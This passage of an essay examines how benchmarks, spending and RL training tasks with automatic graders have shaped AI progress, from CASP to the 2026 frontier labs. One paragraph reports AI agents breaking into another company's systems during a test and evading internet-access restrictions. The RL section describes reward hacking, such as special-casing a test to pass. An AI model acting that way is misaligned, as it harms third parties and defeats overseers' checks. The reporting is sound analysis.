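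Researchers accepted the contest as fair, and drug companies had an obvious interest in the answer. Predictions improved during the first ten years, then progress slowed. In 2016 the best teams still typically scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins, which didn't resemble any with a known shape. In 2018 AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, raised that score to nearly 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 on the hardest proteins and a median of 92.4 across all the proteins in the contest. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it the first Nobel for research driven by a benchmark.

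CASP shows that a field can have an excellent test for a long time before anyone finds a method that does well on it. Several things changed during those 24 years. Laboratories had published a few thousand protein structures by 1994 and about 170,000 by 2020, which gave DeepMind far more training examples. Cheap gene sequencing produced huge collections of related proteins. Academic researchers found that when two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they often touch in the folded protein, and AlphaFold's designers built on this. Deep learning had also matured in other fields, including image recognition.

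Money probably mattered too, because DeepMind could afford to put a full-time team of engineers and scientists on a single problem, which few universities could. CASP offered no large prize, and DeepMind had no protein business to protect. The computing wasn't especially expensive. DeepMind said it trained the 2020 system for a few weeks on equipment comparable to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The team, the data and the methods all came together within a few years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

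The opposite can also happen, as sociologists found in 2017. The Fragile Families Challenge gave researchers data on more than 4,200 American families, collected over 15 years, and asked them to predict how the children and their households were doing when the children were 15. The organisers kept some outcomes secret and scored 160 submissions, many of which used machine learning. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had lost a job. A simple model that used four facts about each family did almost as well.

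A single contest can't show what researchers would achieve in 24 years. The data may have left out important influences on the children's lives, or 4,200 families may have been too few. But much of what happens to a teenager may be unpredictable from any survey, in which case better measurement and more money would barely improve the scores.

### Why reused test sets did less harm than feared

Machine learning researchers ignored statisticians' advice to keep test sets secret and reused the same ones for years. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that one website lists more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, by the statisticians' reasoning, they shouldn't have worked.

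A calculation shows why the statisticians were worried. If researchers choose k programs before seeing any results and test them on n images, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every measured accuracy will be within

√[ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n)]

of the program's true accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so with 15,000 programs the margin is only 2.6 percentage points. But researchers look at earlier results before designing the next program. Someone who uses the scores to work out the answers, like the contestant who combined lists of random guesses about odd and even digits, can produce an error that grows roughly as √(k/n). With more programs than test images, theory no longer provides any useful guarantee.

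Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage a decade of reuse had done. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to label them in the same way. They then ran existing programs on both the old and the new images. These are some of the results, with one guess per image:

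| Program | Benchmark | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When the ImageNet programs had five guesses, the best one lost about 6 points, which Recht and colleagues compare to five years of progress. But the order of the programs hardly changed. On ImageNet the relationship was close to a straight line,

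new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so a program that was 10 points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy into three parts: chance, overfitting to the old test images, and a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Chance would account for only about one point. Later programs lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost more, because researchers had spent more years adjusting them to the same test. Recht and colleagues therefore conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the programs recovered nearly all of their original accuracy.

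This argument depends partly on measuring the loss in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet made about twice as many errors on the new images as on the old ones, while the most accurate program made nearly three times as many, so the later program lost more if the loss is measured as a ratio of errors. Harder images could produce both patterns, because a program that makes few errors can lose few points even when its errors multiply. The stable ranking is stronger evidence than the shrinking gap because it doesn't depend on how the loss is measured.

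Researchers have since suggested why reusing test sets did so little harm. Most teams used the scores to compare programs they were trying to improve, whereas the theoretical worst case requires someone to extract the answers systematically. Mania, Miller and colleagues found in 2019 that different image classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Testing thousands of similar programs on the same test set distorts the scores much less than testing thousands of unrelated ones.

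Rankings also held on quite different images. Salaudeen and Hardt created a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they retrained six important designs from the ImageNet years on it, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This suggests that progress in the contest came from better ways to learn from images, which is a real capability gain, and not just from programs that suited the contest's photographs.

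Hardt doubts that language model benchmarks are as reliable as ImageNet. ImageNet contestants all trained on the same images, whereas each language model developer trains on a different and usually secret collection of text. A weaker model may rank higher because its training text included more material resembling the test. Many of these benchmarks also combine scores from dozens of tasks, and with some methods of combining them, adding a weak model to the ranking can change the order of the top models.

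### The benchmarks people forget

The survey by Ott and colleagues covers forgotten benchmarks as well as famous ones like ImageNet, but its findings are less definite than people who cite it sometimes suggest. An early version covered 1,688 benchmarks. Of the 115 score curves that measured accuracy, 81 (70 per cent) rose quickly and then flattened. In the final version, which covered more benchmarks and many measures besides accuracy, the share was only 35 per cent. The share of stalled benchmarks evidently depends on which ones researchers include and how they sort the curves.

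A flat curve is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have solved the task, run out of ideas or lost interest. Ott and colleagues took their data from a website that collects published results. After checking a sample of papers, they estimated that the site included only about a third of the record scores, so some benchmarks that seem to have stalled may in fact have improved.

Many others never attracted much competition. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. The popular ones covered more kinds of task, and 35 per cent had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Being part of an organised competition made no clear difference. These are rough indications from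 only 40 datasets, but they suggest that prestige and convenience influence which tests a field adopts.

Keeping test questions secret, as DARPA and CASP did, may not prevent a benchmark from becoming useless. Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in language benchmarks with public questions and those with private questions. But their sample included only four benchmarks with private questions, so they could have missed a substantial difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by large numbers of online workers, but they were also newer on average.

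### The missing comparison group

Donoho made the broadest claim for the Common Task Framework in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), arguing that machine learning had succeeded in essentially those fields where researchers had applied the framework systematically. The histories of speech and image recognition fit this claim well. But each covers a single field, and computers also became far faster and digital data far more plentiful over the same period.

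Organisers are less likely to build a shared test for a problem that seems hopeless, so fields with tests would probably have done better than average anyway. Wayne, for example, had reasons to choose speech. By the mid-1980s many people thought the technology was needed and possible in principle, and statistical methods were already showing promise. Success is also easier to recognise in a field with scores. A field without a benchmark might improve steadily and leave no record that a historian could compare with ImageNet's.

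To isolate the effect of shared tests, researchers would need to compare similar fields that adopted them at different times for reasons unrelated to the fields' prospects. The Royal Agricultural Society's rota of prizes partly met this condition, but no one has found an equivalent in AI. Machine translation offers an imperfect comparison. From the late 1970s to 1992, the European Commission funded Eurotra, which employed researchers across Europe but had no automatic test like DARPA's and never produced a working translation system. Its researchers also relied on hand-written linguistic rules, which may explain the failure better than the lack of a test.

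Ott and colleagues found that benchmark results for many AI tasks began to appear in large numbers around 2015 and 2016, when deep learning was spreading from image recognition to other fields. In those cases, a promising method may have led researchers to create and use benchmarks, the reverse of the order in Donoho's account.

Some progress has also come without a dedicated benchmark. Ott and colleagues compared what doctors wanted from AI with the available medical datasets and found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent needs, including help with documentation. Hospitals have since adopted AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Developers built these tools largely on general speech recognition and language models, which did have benchmarks, so shared tests for different tasks may have contributed to them.

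## Spending, computing power and the pace of AI progress

Nobody kept full accounts of spending on speech recognition or protein prediction, so their histories can't show how much of the progress came from spending. Spending on language models is better documented, especially since late 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances before selling shares to the public.

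The argument that commercial incentives drive AI progress assumes a chain of causes. Investors fund an AI company because they expect it to earn a lot. The company spends the money on chips and uses them to run experiments and train models, some of which score higher on benchmarks. Outsiders can measure the money fairly well, the computing power roughly and the experiments hardly at all.

### From expected revenue to chips

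Expectations are hard to measure because they change so fast. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By the second week of November, after a fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Claude's capabilities had not declined in that time. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sale still raised more than $107 billion, including private placements.

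AI companies usually describe their revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. No auditor has checked these figures, and reports about OpenAI conflict. Unnamed sources told Axios in September that its run rate was near $70 billion, but a source told Reuters in October that the company had told investors it was $50 billion.

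Anthropic's filing is more reliable, although auditors usually check only the annual accounts in such documents. The company's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third (the last two figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)). Quarterly growth therefore slowed from about 145 per cent to 47 per cent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for the company's products may be nearing saturation, but one quarter of slower growth is too little evidence to tell.

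Capital spending is the best-measured part of the chain from spending to AI progress, because the largest buyers of chips are public companies. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) adds Oracle and gets $230 billion, a rise of 118 per cent. These growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but that all five spent only $106 billion. The two counts must therefore define capital spending differently, perhaps in how they treat leased equipment. The five companies' spending equalled 2.3 per cent of American GDP in the first nine months of 2026, though some of it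 went abroad and some had little to do with AI.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for all of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Laboratories inside larger companies are harder to assess. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between research and its other businesses, so Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 could have equalled anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

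The amount of computing that a dollar buys also varies. The world's AI chips could do 2.6 times as many basic calculations in late 2026 as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that their capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew more, by a factor of 4.6, because running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

Outsiders know least about what the companies do with the chips. About a quarter of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). In the cases Epoch AI has examined, the final training run, which produces the model customers use, takes a minority of the research computing. Most of the rest goes to experiments the companies don't publish. The usual estimate, that training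 compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, comes from an older Epoch AI article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, and it covers only the training runs of individual models.

### What happened to the scores

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, no single one covers the whole period of rising investment. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model with capability C will score

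1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's questions are of similar difficulty. If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below scores 12 per cent.

Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). For comparison, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4.

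In the best fit with a single change in growth rate, growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But the method for finding accelerations also detected one in 38 per cent of tests on artificial data that contained none. The acceleration is more believable because METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar one in 2024 with a different measure.

The published index uses larger numbers. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 10 points a year between the first two models and 16 a year between the last two. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, so later values may not be exactly comparable.

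METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and a preview of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours soon afterwards. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether the trend continued through the rest of 2026.

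The doubling time of the horizon is also uncertain. The January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the full series since 2019. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This agreement gives some support to the calculations, but both series rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming.

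Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even more sharply. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, 14 months after launch. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles launched in March 2025, the best systems began at a few per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026, so ARC-AGI-2 took more than 11 months to saturate.

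These times are a poor measure of how fast capability was growing, because they also depend on the design of the test. Under the formula for the index, a score rises from 5 to 95 per cent when capability increases by 5.9/α, where α is the benchmark's slope. If capability grows by 0.69 units a year, that takes 17 months for a benchmark with a slope of 6 and 34 months for one with a slope of 3. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, scores will rise suddenly even if the models improve steadily. Flaws in the questions can also distort the times.

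### Dividing progress between computing and methods

Suppose that a company uses 5 times as much computing power as last year to train its best model, and that better algorithms make each calculation 6 times as useful. The company can now train a model that would have needed 30 times as much computing with last year's methods. To divide this gain into shares, researchers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. If compute grows by a factor of g a year and algorithms improve by a factor of a, the share due to compute is

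ln g / (ln g + ln a).

With g = 5 and a = 6, that is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.79), or 47 per cent.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Combined yearly gain | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 100% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

Estimates of the algorithmic gain cover this entire table. Ho and colleagues arrive at a central figure of 6 times a year, but their range runs from 1 to 50. Their calculation starts from the equation

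C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but used the same methods. They had enough data for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's capability and treated what remained as b. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

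e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives an improvement of about 4-fold a year, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to leave that family out. Their b also includes gains from better training data and anything else that raises scores without more training compute.

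We couldn't tell how much progress would slow if the money stopped even from an exact value of k, because researchers also use computing power to find better algorithms. They have to try ideas on real models, often several times and at increasing scale. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the algorithmic gain comes from being able to run more experiments. If it were half of the gain in the example, measured in logarithms, that would add 0.90 (half of 1.79) to the 1.61 from larger training runs and raise the share that depends on compute from 47 to 74 per cent.

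Part of the growth in computing power is an effect of earlier research, because a company would have little reason to spend billions on a training run if its algorithms stopped improving with scale. Dividing credit for progress between computing power and algorithms has the same weakness as the solar panel example, where the saving from each change depended on which change came first. Some methods may also work only in large models, but Ho and colleagues assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this.

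The contributions of computing power and algorithmic progress may be getting harder to separate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed a finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. When researchers pay for AI agents to write and run their experiments, a discovery that looks like pure algorithmic progress may have required a great deal of computing. Companies also buy RL environments to train their models in, and the equation has no separate term for that expense.

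### Results that brought in the money

Much of the investment came after the results it is supposed to explain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. Investment had also followed AlexNet, on a smaller scale. More recently, while raising money, OpenAI told investors that its revenue had grown faster since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers.

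Early AI progress could be cheap because other industries had already paid for most of what it needed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, and huge amounts of text were already in digital form. Neither was produced for language models. If this explains much of the early progress, each later step will cost more than the record since 2022 suggests.

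Some investment came before results. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the company had a successful product. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure and earned $4.6 billion, according to leaked figures in Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). Anthropic could not have earned its 2026 revenue without computing power it had paid for in advance. Results and investment have evidently reinforced each other, but dates alone can't show which contributed more, because investors who expect a breakthrough may invest before it happens even if their money doesn't help cause it.

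The correlation between spending and capability scores is weak evidence that spending drives progress. The logarithm of spending and the capabilities index have both climbed fairly steadily since 2023, so each would also correlate well with anything else that grew at a steady rate, and there are only a few years of data. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need a natural experiment like the Medicare decision on flu vaccines.

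Comparisons between companies are weak evidence, but they suggest that money has a weaker effect than the overall trend implies. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend billions of dollars developing a leading model, and judged that three of them had achieved little. The essay attributes Meta's poor results to dysfunction and changes of leadership. Chinese companies have achieved more with less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Yet GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

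Z.ai's progress may depend partly on money that American companies spent, so the small gap doesn't mean that their spending was wasted. A company that follows can use published methods, avoid ideas that have already failed, and train its own model on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has been trying to limit. Meta is a more useful comparison for the pace at the frontier, because it had plenty of money and the same published research and still fell behind.

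### Diminishing returns, shortages and pauses

According to the equation that Ho and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to capability,

0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units,

or about eight months of progress at the recent average rate. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with no improvement in algorithms would have taken about 500 times as much computing power. A steady rise in the index is therefore compatible with sharply diminishing returns to money, just as chipmakers kept to Moore's law only by hiring many more researchers. The index has no natural unit, however. A gain of 0.39 might be worth far more to customers at the top of the scale than at the bottom, if it is what lets a model finish a job by itself.

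Budgets can't keep multiplying forever. Four of the five large technology companies now spend more on equipment than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI, so they depend increasingly on outside capital. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Lenders and shareholders have so far been willing to provide money, and Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the leading laboratories. Chips and electricity are scarcer than capital. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, as Fitzgerald notes. Samsung expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), and Anthropic warns in its prospectus of delays in connecting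 data centres to the power grid (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026)).

Demand for computing power is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's AI chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Part of any extra spending therefore goes into higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic obtained $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this was a main reason for the company's operating loss. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of computing fell from just over $2 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic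 Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the companies also paused or delayed some work even though they had the money and chips to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

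The commercial incentive to continue was as strong as ever, since OpenAI was seeking new investors and its main competitor was about to sell shares. But the delay seems to have been short. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index. So few leading models come out each year that a delay of a few weeks can't be detected in the data, so we can't yet tell from these pauses how much a longer one would slow progress.

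## Training AI on tasks whose answers can be checked

AI companies now spend some of their research money on practice tasks for their models, each with an automatic grader. DARPA's speech researchers read their scoring program's results and decided what to try next. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training program uses the score to change the model directly, so a person no longer has to act on the quick feedback that Nelson thought a technology needs. According to Barber and Denain, who studied the industry for Epoch AI, the current wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

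### One programming task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its program charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. An AI company can turn fixing this bug into a training task.

1. The company puts a copy of the shop's program on an isolated computer and instructs the model to fix the bug. The model can read and edit the files and run the program.
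2. The model makes several separate attempts, say eight, each from a fresh copy. They differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A grader tests each attempt. The test for an order of exactly $50, which failed before, should now pass, and tests that passed before, such as one for a $20 order, should still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
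5. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices made in the better attempts become more likely and those made in the worse ones less likely.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for the last two steps, gives each attempt a value of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success is

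1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73 per cent.

The grader checks only the finished program, so nobody has to show the model how to find the bug. In a review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy said models trained this way learned on their own to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth until they found an answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other subjects that allow this kind of training. Software can check mathematical proofs, a database can confirm facts, and a game ends in a win or a loss. The guide describes exact checks as preferable to a learned judge, whose errors a model can exploit. Reward hacking is still possible, especially in programming, where tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Tests also reveal little about design. An attempt that adds a special rule for orders of exactly $50 would pass, though a good programmer would correct the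 original rule instead.

### The five conditions of the verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made a general claim about this kind of training, the verifier's law. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, for example, but checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

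According to the law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how well the task meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth).
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution (low noise).
5. The check can rank solutions by quality instead of only accepting or rejecting them (a graded reward).

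The delivery bug meets the first three criteria, and may meet the fourth, depending on the tests. It fails the last because each attempt either passes or doesn't, though Wei notes that averaging many pass-or-fail results also gives a graded measure.

A graded reward matters most while a model is still weak. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a series of OpenAI models tried to reproduce an experiment with 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The attempts in 2023 were so poor that a grader would have found little difference between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for this training. Whether a task can be checked well enough to train on therefore depends partly on how good the model already is.

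Karpathy's shorter list, in *Verifiability*, requires that a model be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. The first requirement isn't on Wei's list, and it excludes a good deal of paid work. For example, a salesperson can tell at once whether a customer has signed a contract, but can't restart the negotiation to try a different approach.

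### Whether the law predicts anything

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that fails any of the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular, so his sample can't show whether AI would have improved more slowly on tasks that are hard to check.

A second difficulty is that companies choose which tasks to train models on. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributed the uneven abilities of language models to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He thinks laboratories favour programming because it pays, and leave out many tasks that they could check just as easily. One of his examples is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some of the best models recommended walking, although the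 car has to be there. The question has an obvious right answer that a program could check, so based on the law alone, one would expect models to get it right. Models also miscounted the letters in "strawberry" until developers fixed the problem.

Karpathy's other example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes this to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the model's initial training text. This supports the part of his account about laboratories' choices but not the part about checking answers, because the model learned from records of games rather than from rewards for winning.

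This addition makes the account fit the facts better but also makes it harder to refute. If AI does badly at a checkable task, a defender can reply that no laboratory cared about it. A real test would require rating tasks in advance, finding out how much training each one received, and checking whether the more checkable tasks improved more for the same amount of training. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) supplies the ratings. It uses a language model to judge how feasible a training environment would be for each task in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. But the instructions for the ratings assume that reinforcement learning will help most with the tasks that score highly, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Later performance could still prove the ratings wrong. The amount of training is harder to find out because companies keep it secret.

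The law in its general form also gives no dates. Biologists could score predictions of protein structure from 1994, so a forecaster who relied on the law would have correctly predicted the eventual success but might have expected it 20 years too early. Wei does expect that within a few years AI will solve the solvable problems that meet all five conditions. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by generating and testing huge numbers of candidates. This version of the law can be tested, provided that someone lists the solvable problems beforehand.

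### The market for practice tasks

What AI laboratories buy is some of the best evidence of what they care about. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine others. The 18 worked at companies that build RL environments, at leading AI developers and at newer laboratories. Barber and Denain published the results around the start of 2026 and expected the market to look quite different within a year.

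| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, an office messaging service | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't establish that the company spent the money. $1 billion would be small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research in 2026.

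Mathematics and programming tasks came first. Mathematics problems need little more than a question and an answer, but one supplier said that training on them carried over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Demand for programming tasks remained strong, and the tasks were becoming more like a programmer's whole working day, involving project-tracking software as well as code. The fastest growth seemed to be in office work, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or summarising sales in a spreadsheet. A founder who expected this part of the market to grow very quickly explained that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This matches the argument that measurement and money drive AI progress, but the founder sells to the laboratories and so has reasons to talk up demand.

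The move into office work suggests that whether a job's results can be checked isn't fixed. Spreadsheets were no easier to mark in 2025 than before, but AI companies began paying people to build replicas of office software, write tasks and prepare the correct results. When the reward is large enough, companies can pay to make work measurable, so measurable benchmarks and commercial incentives are then no longer independent premises in the argument about AI progress.

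Spending money on training tasks doesn't always produce good ones. The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, and one founder said that a grader needs many rounds of correction before a high reward reliably means that the model did the task. They also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. Experts were fairly easy to find, but someone had to supervise them and check that they weren't using a language model to write the tasks. One researcher at a laboratory complained that many replicas of websites were too buggy to be useful.

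Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that companies should pay more for each task. They founded Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so they gain if customers agree. They assume that a model will soon write about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt, that it makes 64 attempts, and that computing costs $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. One training run then costs

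500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. A company that spends this much on computing, they say, would be foolish to save money with a $100 task that teaches the model little.

The reasoning is partly sound, because a bad grader wastes every attempt it marks, but it doesn't show that spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on computing. That depends on how much better a $2,000 task is than a $500 one, and the essay has no data on this. The price to customers also overstates the cost of computing unless the company could otherwise have sold all of that capacity. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which was typical when the essay was written, five runs would have cost $480. The essay predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Several months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still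 below that.

### How far the gains spread

If the gains from training on checkable tasks spread to other tasks, training on a few well-measured subjects could improve AI at everything else too. Otherwise, companies would have to pay separately for progress in each kind of work.

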